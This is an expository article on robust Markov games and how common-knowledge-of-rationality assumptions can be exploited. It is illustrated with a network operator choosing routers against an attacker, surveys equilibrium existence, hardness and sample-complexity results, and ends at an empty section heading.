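# Worst-Case Adversaries in Markov Games and the Exploitation of Common-Knowledge Assumptions

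## Markov games, worst-case models and common knowledge

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is a model of several players who act repeatedly in a shared environment. At each step, every player chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state that depends on the old state, all the players' actions and chance. Researchers have used the model for pricing, fisheries, inspection and game-playing programs (*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*). It also suits network security, where an attacker and a defender act on the same machines.

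Planning with such a model requires assumptions about the environment and the other players. Estimates of the environment's behavior are rarely exact, so a cautious planner may look for the plan that does best under the worst model it considers possible. The usual assumption about the other players is that they are rational, meaning that each pursues its own reward competently, each knows what the others want, and all of them know this about one another. Both kinds of assumption can fail, and sometimes another party benefits from making them fail.

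### One decision-maker

A Markov game with a single player is called a Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, lists its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

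Consider a network operator who sends traffic through one of two routers. Router 1 is fast and earns 4 units of reward per step, but with probability 0.3 the load then brings the network down. Router 2 is slow, earns 3 and never causes a breakdown. After a breakdown, the network spends one step in repair, earning nothing, and then comes back up. The network therefore has two states, "up" and "repair", and the operator chooses a router only in the "up" state.

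A policy is a rule that gives the operator's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. More elaborate policies may depend on the whole history. In an ordinary decision process they bring no advantage: as Grand-Clément proves for finitely many states and actions, some policy that looks only at the current state and never randomises is the best from every starting point. The value of a policy is the total reward that it yields on average, with later rewards counting for less:

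V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step from now counts for nine tenths of the same reward now. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the process ends after any given step. Grand-Clément notes that the model worked this way in the 1950s.

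Let V be the value of always using router 1, starting when the network is up. The operator earns 4 immediately. With probability 0.7 the network stays up and is again worth V, and with probability 0.3 it goes into repair, which is worth 0.9V because the operator waits one step and then starts afresh. So V = 4 + 0.9(0.7V + 0.3 × 0.9V), which gives V ≈ 31.5. Router 2 earns 3 at every step, worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, so router 1 is slightly better. If the breakdown probability were 0.5, router 1's value would fall to about 27.6 and router 2 would be better. An operator who considered only the present step would choose router 1 in both cases, since 4 exceeds 3.

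### Several decision-makers

We can now add an attacker who strikes one of the two routers at each step, at the same moment as the operator acts. The operator's reward depends on which router the attacker hits, and the chance of a breakdown may too. The attacker receives its own rewards. This is a Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward function for each player, and transition probabilities that depend on the state and every player's action. The game may run for a fixed number of steps or continue indefinitely with discounted rewards.

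Each player still has policies and values, but the value of the operator's policy now also depends on the attacker's policy, so no router is best regardless of what the attacker does. If the attacker's policy depends only on the current state and never changes, the operator again faces a Markov decision process, because it can treat the attacker's behaviour as another source of chance. Likewise, if the victim's policy is fixed, finding the most damaging attack is an ordinary single-player decision problem.

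Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley treated two players with directly opposed interests and proved that they have an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. Fink later extended the result to any number of players with arbitrary rewards. The extension matters for security because an attacker's gain is seldom exactly the defender's loss. For example, one attacker may want to copy a file and another to delete it.

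### Best responses, equilibria and safe play

The main concepts of game theory are easiest to see in a single step. Suppose the network is up and the game is about to end, so only immediate rewards count. Each cell of the table shows the operator's reward, then the attacker's.

| | Attacker strikes router 1 | Attacker strikes router 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator uses router 1** | 0, 5 | 4, 0 |
| **Operator uses router 2** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

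The attacker gains the most when it catches traffic on router 1. It gains something there even when the router is idle, because the router stores logs worth stealing.

A player's best response is a strategy that earns it the most against a particular strategy of the other player. If the attacker strikes router 1, the operator's best response is to use router 2, which earns 3 instead of 0. If the attacker strikes router 2, the operator's best response is to use router 1, which earns 4 instead of 1. A dominant strategy is a strategy that is best whatever the other player does. The operator has none, but striking router 1 is dominant for the attacker. When the operator uses router 1, it earns the attacker 5 instead of 0, and when the operator uses router 2, it earns the attacker 2 instead of 1.

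A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Here the attacker strikes router 1 and earns 2, and the operator uses router 2 and earns 3. This is the only equilibrium because a rational attacker always plays its dominant strategy.

A security strategy, or maximin strategy, maximises a player's reward against the worst possible opponent. If the operator uses router 1 with probability x, it earns 3(1 − x) on average when the attacker strikes router 1, and 4x + (1 − x), or 1 + 3x, when the attacker strikes router 2. The smaller of these two amounts is largest when they are equal, at x = 1/3, where the operator earns 2 on average whatever the attacker does. Without randomising, the operator could guarantee itself only 1.

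The security strategy depends only on the operator's own rewards, the first number in each cell. An operator who plays it doesn't need to know what the attacker wants or how well the attacker reasons. To find the equilibrium, however, the operator had to predict the attacker's choice from the attacker's rewards. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, both kinds of reasoning lead to the same value. In games like this one they lead to different values, and most of the opportunity for deception comes from that difference.

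All of this carries over to games with many steps. For a game of fixed length, one can start at the last step and work backwards, a procedure called backward induction. At each earlier step, every cell of the table holds the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, and one solves that table as above. The operator's choice between routers then accounts for breakdowns as well as today's traffic.

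### Common knowledge of payoffs and of rationality

To predict that the attacker will strike router 1, the operator must have the right numbers for the attacker's rewards and must separately believe that the attacker acts on them. Economists usually make the much stronger assumption that both facts are common knowledge.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, define these ideas precisely. A player is rational if its action maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs. A fact is mutual knowledge if every player knows it. It is common knowledge if every player knows it, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. If a manager writes privately to two employees about a planned closure, the closure is mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, because neither employee can tell whether the other knows. If the manager announces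 it to both in the same room, it becomes common knowledge, because each sees the other hear it. The endless hierarchy is the standard account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge, though philosophers and economists have also proposed weaker notions for cases where the strict one seems unattainable.

The router game needs only the lowest levels of that hierarchy. The attacker has a dominant strategy, so it needs no theory of the operator, and the operator needs to know only the attacker's rewards and that the attacker is rational. When neither player has a dominant strategy, each player's choice depends on what it expects the other to expect, so the analysis relies more heavily on the common-knowledge assumption.

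Common knowledge of payoffs does not imply common knowledge of rationality. In an example from Aumann and Brandenburger, two players, Rowena and Colin, each receive 2 if they choose C and c, 1 if they choose D and d, and nothing otherwise, and these payoffs are common knowledge between them. In the case considered, both players are rational and choose D and d, but Rowena assigns probability 1/2 to Colin being an irrational type who picks d for an expected payoff of 1/2 when c would give him 1. She knows his payoffs but is not certain that he will maximize his expected payoff. The router game shows the reverse problem when the operator is wrong about the attacker's payoffs. The operator may be correctly certain that the attacker is rational and still predict the wrong strike.

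In multi-agent reinforcement learning, programs learn policies while others learn or act alongside them. McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inception* that a player using any standard algorithm for this implicitly assumes common knowledge of rationality.

### Three kinds of adversary

Writers on these models use the word "adversary" for nature, for an attacker who tampers with the environment, and for an opposing player, although the three differ in what they control, what they know and whether they exist. One reason for the shared term is that a decision-maker who plans for the worst model is formally one side of a two-player zero-sum game. According to Grand-Clément, Satia and Lave noted the resemblance to stochastic games in 1973, in the first paper on robust decision processes.

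**Nature** is an imaginary opponent used for cautious planning. Suppose that the operator's records are compatible with any breakdown probability for router 1 between 0.1 and 0.5. A robust planner assumes that nature picks the worst figure, 0.5, and so chooses router 2, which has a guaranteed value of 30. Nature controls the transition probabilities within limits set by the planner, and it knows the planner's policy when it chooses. Its only aim is to minimize the planner's value. In the basic version, nature makes one choice before the process starts and keeps to it, while the planner may adapt to what it observes. If the breakdown probability is really 0.3, the operator loses about 1.5 units of value by choosing router 2.

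**An attacker who alters the environment** is a real party. It might load faulty firmware onto router 1 so that the network fails more often, or feed false performance figures into the data from which the operator learns. It controls some of the transition probabilities, rewards or records, within the limits of its access and budget, and it can change its tampering from one step to the next. How much it knows is an empirical question, since it may understand the network better than the operator does or may have to guess. It may also have a narrower aim than maximum harm, such as steering traffic onto a router that it can read.

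Planning against nature gives some protection here, because a guarantee for every model in a range holds regardless of why the true model is in that range. The operator who has settled on router 2 loses nothing to bad firmware on router 1. But the operator's range included only breakdowns caused by router 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who slows down router 2.

An opposing player leaves the machines and the operator's own rewards unchanged, but it controls its own actions and what it lets others believe about it. In the model of McMahan and colleagues, the attacker knows both players' reward functions, while the victim knows its own and has only an alleged version of the attacker's, which the attacker may have planted. Both players know the transition probabilities. Reward poisoning instead corrupts the victim's perception of its own rewards. A victim that knows its own preferences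 can resist that, but an attacker's preferences are usually private and therefore easier to fake.

Suppose the attacker persuades the operator that it cares only about router 2. The operator, who takes the attacker to be rational, expects a strike there and sends its traffic through router 1. The attacker then strikes router 1 and earns 5 instead of 2, while the operator earns 0 instead of 3. The operator reasoned correctly from a false premise. Even without deception, an operator who relied on the equilibrium earns only 1 if the attacker strikes router 2 by mistake, out of spite or as an experiment. Programs that learn by practice have a related weakness, since an opponent can search for strategies they never encountered in training.

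How much the operator can lose depends on which attacker behaviour it considers possible. McMahan and colleagues describe a victim by the set of attacker policies it considers possible, and assume that it maximises its worst-case return over that set. A naive victim considers only one policy possible. A secure victim considers all of them possible and plays its security strategy. A victim that assumes rationality considers only the policies that solve the game as it understands it. In the router game, the secure operator earns 2 in every case. The operator that assumes rationality earns 3 if it is right about the attacker, 1 if the attacker behaves oddly, and 0 if the attacker has deceived it.

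Caution about breakdowns changes none of these figures, because the range of models concerns the routers and the error concerns the attacker. An agent can be robust to uncertainty about the routers and still trust a false assumption about the attacker. The theorems, calculations and experiments in this field all bear on when planning for the worst protects an agent and when an assumption about the others leaves it open to exploitation.

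## Theory of several players who each fear the worst model

When several players each plan for the worst model, each must also predict the others, whose choices depend on what they fear in turn.

Model errors can do more damage with several players than with one, because an error that changes one player's choice can change everybody's. In *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) construct a game between a fisherman, who fishes legally or illegally, and the police, who patrol or stay away. The state is the number of punishments so far, and the fisherman loses his licence at the hundredth. One parameter governs the environment. Changing it from 0.049 to 0.051 changes the equilibrium they compute from one that ends with a revoked licence to one with no punishment at all, while their robust equilibrium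 stays the same.

### From robust one-shot games to robust Markov games

Harsanyi's theory of Bayesian games, the classical treatment of uncertain payoffs, gives players a probability distribution over the possible payoffs. *Robust game theory* (Aghassi and Bertsimas, 2006) drops the distribution. In its one-shot games, players know only that the payoffs lie in a certain set, and in a robust equilibrium each player maximises its worst-case expected payoff given the others' strategies. The ex post equilibrium, an older concept that also needs no distribution, is a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium whatever the true payoffs are. Every ex post equilibrium is also a robust equilibrium. Some games have no ex post equilibrium, but Aghassi and Bertsimas proved that every finite game with a bounded set of payoffs has a robust one.

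Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011), in *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control*, extended the idea to Markov games with discounted rewards in which no player knows the true data. They proved that equilibria exist and gave a mathematical program for computing them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, brought the model to reinforcement learning. They were motivated by autonomous car racing, where policies trained in a simulator often perform poorly on a real track.

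To define the equilibrium, let π = (π₁, …, πₙ) be the policies of the n players and let 𝒰ᵢ be player i's uncertainty set, the models that it treats as admissible. Player i's robust value is its value under the worst of these models:

Vᵢ(π) = min over G in 𝒰ᵢ of Vᵢ(π; G)

The policies π form a robust Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its robust value, from any state, by changing only its own policy. When player i considers a change, the other players' policies stay fixed and only the model varies. A robust equilibrium therefore protects a player only against errors about the environment.

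### A separate nature for each player

The model that is worst for one player may be very good for another, so each player has its own nature in the definition. Zhang and colleagues give nature a separate policy against each agent. Shi and colleagues describe the result as a game with 2n participants, made up of n agents and n natural adversaries.

A zero-sum game generally stops being zero-sum when each player fears its own worst model. Suppose the network operator's fast router, router 1, breaks down with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, and an attacker's reward is always the negative of the operator's. The operator fears frequent breakdowns, so it calculates with 0.5 and values always using router 1 at 27.6. The attacker fears rare breakdowns, so it calculates with 0.1. The operator would then earn 36.7, so the attacker values the same behaviour at −36.7. The two robust values add up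 to −9.1 instead of zero. If the operator always uses router 2, which never breaks down, both players agree on the model, and their values of 30 and −30 cancel.

In general, if v(G) is the first player's value under model G, the robust values of the two players add up to min v(G) − max v(G), the negative of the spread of possible values. A constant spread would not matter, because subtracting a constant from a player's payoff leaves its choices unchanged. In the example, however, the spread depends on which router the operator uses. Both players can gain by choosing behaviour whose consequences are more certain, so they have a common interest that the original game lacked.

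The two robust values also cannot both be correct, because no single breakdown probability produces 27.6 for one player and −36.7 for the other. Each value is a bound on what one player will receive, and the pair is not a forecast of the game's outcome.

### Why an equilibrium exists

The existence proof resembles Nash's proof for ordinary games. In a one-shot game, suppose the payoff matrix can be any member of a fixed, bounded set. If the other players' strategies are held fixed, a player's expected payoff under each matrix is linear in its own action probabilities. The player's worst-case payoff is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave. This means that a mixture of two strategies guarantees at least the corresponding average of what each guarantees alone. Therefore, if two strategies are best responses, every mixture of them is also a best response.

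A player's best responses therefore always form a non-empty convex set. Worst-case payoffs also vary continuously with the policies, so a limit of best responses is a best response to the limiting policies. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a robust Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies in which each policy is a best response to the others.

In *Roping in Uncertainty*, McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024) extend the argument to Markov games of fixed length. They apply it to the last step and then work backwards, adding the worst-case value of the future to each earlier step. This works because they assume state-rectangular uncertainty, meaning that nature's choice in one state does not limit its choice in another. Nature's later choices therefore don't restrict its present one, and each step is a separate one-shot game. Their theorem also covers some reward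 sets that change with the players' policies.

For discounted games without end, Zhang and colleagues state that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the uncertainty sets are compact (closed and bounded). According to *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025), neither backward induction nor the proof for discounted games works for games in which players care about their average reward over an infinite future. Backward induction needs a last step, and the proof for discounted games requires a robust Bellman equation to have exactly one solution. This equation expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors.

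Knowing that an equilibrium exists doesn't provide a way to find it. Zhang and colleagues proposed a version of Q-learning, which improves its estimates of the value of actions through repeated play, but their proof that it converges requires restrictive conditions.

### Caution as a penalty on policies

McMahan and colleagues show that a robust game with uncertain rewards is equivalent to an ordinary game in which each player pays a penalty that depends on the policies. The one-shot case needs only a line of algebra. Let x be a player's probabilities over its own actions, y the probabilities over the other players' actions, and r the matrix of the player's nominal rewards, which are its best single estimates of the true ones. Nature adds a matrix of errors R from a set ℛ. The player's worst-case payoff is

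min over R in ℛ of xᵀ(r + R)y = xᵀry − Ω(x, y), where Ω(x, y) = max over R in ℛ of −xᵀRy

The penalty Ω is the largest loss that nature can cause, given how everyone plays. For every choice of policies, each player's payoff is the same in the robust game as in the penalised game, so the two games have the same equilibria. With state-rectangular uncertainty, working backwards again shows that the equivalence holds in each state and at each step of a Markov game. When the transition probabilities are uncertain, the penalty also depends on the value of later states, because nature causes losses by making low-value states more likely.

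The shape of the uncertainty set determines how caution changes behaviour. Suppose each entry of the reward matrix may be wrong by at most α. Nature then lowers every entry by α, whatever the players do. The probabilities of all the cells add up to 1, so the penalty Ω is always α. The robust game therefore has the same equilibria as the nominal game, although the players expect lower payoffs. This remains true in a Markov game with uncertain rewards if α is the same in every state. If α differs between states, players have a reason to avoid those where their rewards are less certain.

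Now suppose that the errors lie in a Euclidean ball, so that the squares of all the entries of R add up to at most α². Nature can then make a large error in one cell only by making smaller errors elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it does the most damage by making the error in each cell proportional to the probability of that cell, and the penalty is

Ω(x, y) = α‖x‖‖y‖

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities in x. A player that always takes the same action has ‖x‖ = 1, while a player that mixes two actions equally has ‖x‖ ≈ 0.71. If two players each stick to one action, the penalty is α, because nature can concentrate its whole error on the one cell that matters. If both mix two actions equally, nature must spread the error over four cells, and the penalty falls to α/2. Caution of this kind makes players randomise more than they otherwise would. The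 incentive weakens when the opponent already randomises, since ‖y‖ is then smaller.

Many learning algorithms already penalise policies to stabilise training, which machine-learning researchers call regularisation. The equivalence means that some of these algorithms already compute robust equilibria, and that algorithms for penalised games can also solve robust ones. The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the penalty. A penalty that is a product of norms corresponds to a fixed ball of reward errors. McMahan and colleagues match the popular entropy penalty to an uncertainty set that changes with the players' own policies, which is harder to interpret as protection against a definite range of errors.

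### Why uncertain zero-sum games can be hard to solve

Linear programming solves ordinary two-player zero-sum matrix games in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size. McMahan and colleagues prove that when the rewards are uncertain, computing a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, even in a game with a single step, so the problem probably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

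PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The argument that a solution exists resembles following a path through an enormous graph from one end to the other. The path may be exponentially long, so knowing that it ends is little help in finding the solution. Computing a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game is one of the hardest problems in the class. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD. No one knows such an algorithm.

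The proof turns an arbitrary two-player game with payoff matrices A and B into an uncertain zero-sum game. Subtracting a constant from each matrix makes every entry nonpositive without changing the equilibria. In the zero-sum game, the first player's nominal reward is (A − B)/2, and each entry can be wrong by up to |A + B|/2. Because A + B has no positive entries, the first player's worst case is (A − B)/2 + (A + B)/2 = A. The second player's nominal reward is (B − A)/2, and its worst case is B. Each player therefore behaves exactly as in the original game.

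The construction turns the one-step router game from the introduction into the following zero-sum game. Each cell shows the operator's nominal reward and the margin of error, and the attacker's reward is always the negative of the operator's.

| | Attacker strikes router 1 | Attacker strikes router 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator uses router 1** | −2 ± 2 | 2.5 ± 2.5 |
| **Operator uses router 2** | 1 ± 2 | 0.5 ± 3.5 |

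The operator's worst-case rewards are −4 and 0 in the first row and −1 and −3 in the second. Adding 4 to each gives 0, 4, 3 and 1, its rewards in the original game. The attacker's worst-case rewards are 0 and −5 in the first row and −3 and −4 in the second. Adding 5 to each gives 5, 0, 2 and 1, also its original rewards.

The uncertainty has the simplest structure, since the error in one cell does not restrict the error in any other. The difficulty arises because the margins differ between cells. The penalty is then the average margin, weighted by the product of the two players' probabilities, so each player's choice affects how much uncertainty the other faces. McMahan and colleagues extend the result to games with known rewards and uncertain transitions, which are PPAD-hard to solve with only two states and two steps.

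They also identify a class of games that remains tractable. They call a two-player zero-sum robust game with state-rectangular reward uncertainty *efficiently player-decomposable* if, for each player, state and step, the penalty is the sum of one function of the player's own policy and another of the opponent's policy. Each function must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, and must be known in advance or computable in polynomial time. The function of the opponent's policy is the same whichever policy the player chooses, so only the penalty on the player's own policy effectively influences its choice. Adding the opponent's penalty to the player's payoff therefore leaves its choices unchanged, and it makes the penalised game zero-sum again. Known algorithms solve such games in polynomial time.

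The Euclidean ball over the whole matrix does not qualify, because its penalty is the product of the norms of the two players' strategies, and the hardness proof doesn't cover it either. A closely related set that qualifies limits the errors across the player's own actions to a Euclidean length of at most α for each action of the opponent. Nature can then use the full α against every opposing action, so the penalty is α‖x‖ whatever the opponent's probabilities are. The matrix norms that *Roping in Uncertainty* lists for its tractable sets conflict with its own lemma on dual norms, so the set described here follows the lemma. A uniform margin on every entry is easier still, because the penalty is constant and the players still face the original zero-sum game.

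A modeller can therefore sometimes choose between realism and tractability. The problem is easy to solve if an operator is equally unsure about every combination of router and attack, but it may be hard if the operator knows much more about some combinations than others, which is more likely.

### How many samples the players need

So far the players knew the nominal model, meaning the rewards and transition probabilities from which nature's permitted changes start, but in practice players or their designers often estimate it from data. In the usual theoretical setting, an algorithm can query a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and joint action (one action per player). The algorithm's sample complexity is the number of queries it needs to find an approximate equilibrium.

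The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. Ten players with five actions each have 50 individual actions but almost ten million joint actions. Dependence on this number is called the curse of multiagency. For ordinary Markov games, researchers can avoid it by replacing Nash equilibrium with a weaker concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random and privately recommends to each player its part, and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. The stricter correlated equilibrium requires that no player can gain by disobeying even after seeing its recommendation. Linear programming finds both in polynomial time. The robust versions replace each player's value with its worst-case value.

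The table compares the main results that assume a generative model. S is the number of states, H the number of steps, ε the permitted error, ∏Aᵢ the number of joint actions, ΣAᵢ the sum of the players' action counts, and A* the largest number of actions any player has. Most of the results measure uncertainty by total variation, so with a radius of ρ, nature may shift up to ρ of the probability from one set of next states to another. D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest of the players' radii. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

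| Result | Uncertainty set | Robust equilibrium | Samples | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and others, 2023 | Separate for each state and joint action | Nash | S⁴(∏Aᵢ)³H⁴/ε² | Designed for existing data; Shi and colleagues converted the bound |
| Shi and colleagues, upper bound | Total variation, separate for each state and joint action | Nash, correlated, coarse correlated | SH³D∏Aᵢ/ε² | Positive radii; ε at most √D; equal samples of every joint action |
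| Shi and colleagues, lower bound | Same | Same | SH³DA*/ε² | Radii bounded away from 1; H above about 11; small ε; sampling plan fixed in advance |
| Jiao and Li | Contamination | Coarse correlated | SH³DΣAᵢ/ε² | Same contamination level θ for all players; D is the smaller of H and 1/θ |
| Later work by Shi and others | Total variation around an average over the other players' actions | Coarse correlated | SH⁶DΣAᵢ/ε⁴ | Positive radii; the set depends on the policies |
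| Wang | Total variation, separate for each state and joint action | Coarse correlated | SA*H⁵D⁴/ε⁴ | Known rewards; any radii; adaptive sampling |

Shi and colleagues found that robustness need not require extra samples. Their upper bound matches the corresponding bound for ordinary games when the radii are small and is lower when they are large. With a large radius, the worst-case model puts much of the probability on the worst state whatever the players do, so differences between later states matter less and the players need to know less about them. The upper and lower bounds depend on S, H, D and ε in the same way, but the upper bound contains the product of the players' numbers of actions, while the lower bound contains only the largest of those numbers.

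Until late 2026, researchers had avoided the product for robust games only by changing the uncertainty set or adding conditions. In Jiao and Li's contamination model, nature chooses the next state freely with probability θ, and otherwise the next state follows the nominal model. Ma and others kept the standard sets but limited their size. Shi and colleagues object that when the target accuracy is high, this limit can become so tight that the robust game hardly differs from an ordinary one.

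In November 2026, Wang proved in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that one can avoid the product without changing the standard set. The main obstacle was that the average of the worst cases can differ from the worst case of the average. Wang gives an example with a radius of 1/2 and two next states, worth 0 and 1. The other players choose between two actions with equal probability, each leading to a different state. The actions have worst-case values of 0 and 1/2, which average 1/4. If one averages the transitions first, each state has probability 1/2, nature shifts the probability of the state worth 1 to the state worth 0, and the value is 0. For the same reason, no estimate of the worst-case value from a single sampled next state is correct on average, although algorithms for ordinary games rely on single-sample estimates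 that are.

Wang's algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state, the players repeatedly play a one-shot game whose payoffs include the worst-case value of the future. In every round, they draw a joint action from their current strategies, and the simulator returns a batch of next states for that joint action alone, so the algorithm never has to examine every joint action. Each player uses this shared batch to estimate its own worst-case payoff, then shifts probability towards actions that have done well. For a batch of size n, the average error of the estimate is at most the range of future values divided by 2√n, however many states there are.

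ε appears to the fourth power because of the batches, so halving the permitted error multiplies the number of samples by sixteen, compared with four for Shi and colleagues. The new bound is smaller when ∏Aᵢ/A* exceeds H²D³/ε². With ten steps, a radius of 0.2, an error of 0.5 and five actions per player, that threshold is 50,000, which takes eight players to exceed, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a defender and a single attacker, the older bound is usually better. How much Wang's bound can be improved is also unclear, because the existing lower bound assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance, while Wang's algorithm chooses its samples as it runs.

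As of November 2026, the number of samples need not grow with the number of joint actions if a robust coarse correlated equilibrium is enough. For Nash equilibria, exponential growth in the number of players can be unavoidable even in ordinary games. These results assume that one can list all the states. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) uses linear approximations to address games with too many states to list. It notes that earlier work by Zheng and Lin on such games needs a restrictive extra assumption and still suffers from the curse of multiagency when applied to a finite list of states.

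The weaker equilibrium suits a company that trains a fleet of robots, because the company can supply the mediator itself. It is less suitable for an attacker and a defender, who have no mediator that both would obey. For them, a coarse correlated equilibrium at best describes average behaviour after they have adapted to each other for a long time.

### What the players must know about one another

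To compute its part of a robust Nash equilibrium, a player must predict what the others will do, which requires knowing their nominal rewards, their uncertainty sets and that they plan for the worst. In the model of Aghassi and Bertsimas, as *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-Averse Players* (2016) describes it, the players' use of robust optimisation is common knowledge. The model replaces common knowledge of the payoffs with common knowledge of how players handle their uncertainty about them.

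The uncertain router game shows what happens when this new assumption fails. A cautious attacker always strikes router 1, because its worst-case reward is higher there whichever router the operator uses. The operator therefore uses router 2, which guarantees it −1. Suppose instead that the attacker takes the nominal rewards at face value. If it expects the operator to use router 2, it earns −1 by striking router 1 and −0.5 by striking router 2, so it strikes router 2. The operator's guarantee falls from −1 to −3. The operator was right about the nominal rewards, the margins of error and the attacker's rationality, and was wrong only about how cautious the attacker was. An attacker could also encourage this mistake by appearing more cautious than it is.

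Zhang and colleagues give uncertainty about other agents' rewards as a reason for studying robust games, but their definition doesn't fully capture this uncertainty. The nature that opposes an agent alters only that agent's reward, while the other agents' policies stay fixed at equilibrium. Their Q-learning algorithm so has to maintain value estimates for every agent to compute the equilibrium. The algorithms of Shi and colleagues and of Wang also take every player's radius as an input. This is reasonable when one designer trains all the players together, but a defender doesn't have access to an attacker's radius.

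Learning through repeated play weakens the common-knowledge requirement. In Wang's algorithm, a player updates its strategy from its own estimated payoffs and radius, without reasoning about what the others fear. But the other players must also train and follow the same learning rule, so observing them in training can replace knowing what the eventual opponent fears only if that opponent behaves like the training partners.

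A player can also treat the other players' policies as uncertain. Wang cites work by Li and others that trains agents against worst-case changes in other agents' policies. Taken to the limit, this approach leads back to the security strategy. In the uncertain router game, the operator would then use router 1 with probability 1/3 and guarantee itself −2 against any attacker and any admissible rewards. The robust equilibrium guarantees the operator −1 against a cautious attacker but only −3 if the attacker is bold.

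## What common knowledge of rationality and payoffs implies, and how it fails

Common knowledge of rationality and payoffs lets a player rule out some of what the others might do, but often not enough to predict what they will do.

### Deleting strategies that no belief supports

Suppose a network operator has two fast routers, 1 and 2, and a slow backup, router 3. An attacker can strike router 1, strike router 2, or flood both, which is expensive. The game lasts one step. Each cell of the payoff table shows the operator's reward, then the attacker's.

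| | Attacker strikes router 1 | Attacker strikes router 2 | Attacker floods both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator uses router 1** | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Operator uses router 2** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **Operator uses router 3** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |

Flooding is never the attacker's best response. Tossing a coin between the two single strikes earns the attacker 2 on average against either fast router and 0 against router 3, while flooding earns 1 and −1. Whatever the attacker expects the operator to do, at least one single strike does as well as the coin toss and therefore better than flooding, so a rational attacker never floods. An operator who knows the attacker's payoffs and rationality can therefore delete the third column.

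Router 3 was worth using only if a flood was more likely than not. Without floods, one of the fast routers always earns at least 2 on average, so the operator never uses router 3. An attacker who can follow this reasoning deletes router 3's row. The deletions stop there, because each of the four remaining strategies is a best response to another of the four.

The surviving strategies are called rationalizable. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, developed the concept independently. Bernheim assumes that players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events and that it is common knowledge that everyone is rational. A strategy is rationalizable if a player can justify it by a belief about the others' choices, justify those choices by beliefs the others might hold, and so on without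 end.

Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, describe the equivalence with repeated deletion, which removes at each round every strategy that some other strategy, possibly a randomised one, beats whatever the other players do. With three or more players, the equivalence holds only if a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated. Bernheim and Pearce required players to treat the others' choices as independent, which rules out more strategies. A defender who faces two attackers should be careful about the stricter version, since the attackers may be coordinating.

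With no assumption about the attacker, the operator can guarantee itself a payoff of only 1, by using router 3. Once the deletions have ruled out a flood, it can guarantee itself 2 by tossing a coin between the fast routers. If the attacker floods both fast routers anyway, the operator earns nothing.

### Why rational players can miss the equilibrium

In the only Nash equilibrium of this game, both players choose between routers 1 and 2 with equal probability. Common knowledge of rationality does not require them to do so. The operator might use router 1 because it expects a strike on router 2. It might expect that strike because it thinks the attacker expects traffic on router 2, and it might think the attacker expects this because the attacker believes the operator fears a strike on router 1. That fear makes sense if the attacker expects traffic on router 1, which returns the reasoning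 to its start, so the cycle justifies all four strategies.

The attacker may correctly guess where the traffic will go and strike router 1. The operator then earns 0, even though both players' rationality is common knowledge. The operator's belief about the attacker's choice was wrong, although it was consistent with everything the operator knew.

A Nash equilibrium requires beliefs that are correct as well as consistent. Aumann and Brandenburger proved that if two players both know the payoffs, that both are rational, and each other's conjectures (the probabilities each assigns to the other's actions), then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Common knowledge of rationality and payoffs does not generally determine the conjectures.

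Bernheim accepts that an equilibrium can be plausible if players learn each other's conjectures by talking beforehand or through a shared convention, but he rejects the argument that repetition must lead to one. If the players know they will meet again, the repeated game is a new game, and they again choose their strategies without seeing each other's. The same objection applies to a Markov game, in which a strategy is a plan for the whole sequence of states. Bernheim also gives an example in which both players would prefer to miss the equilibrium. Each gets 3 at the equilibrium, but would get 3.5 on average if they tried to outguess each other with two other strategies and were equally good at it.

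### Unknown payoffs as types

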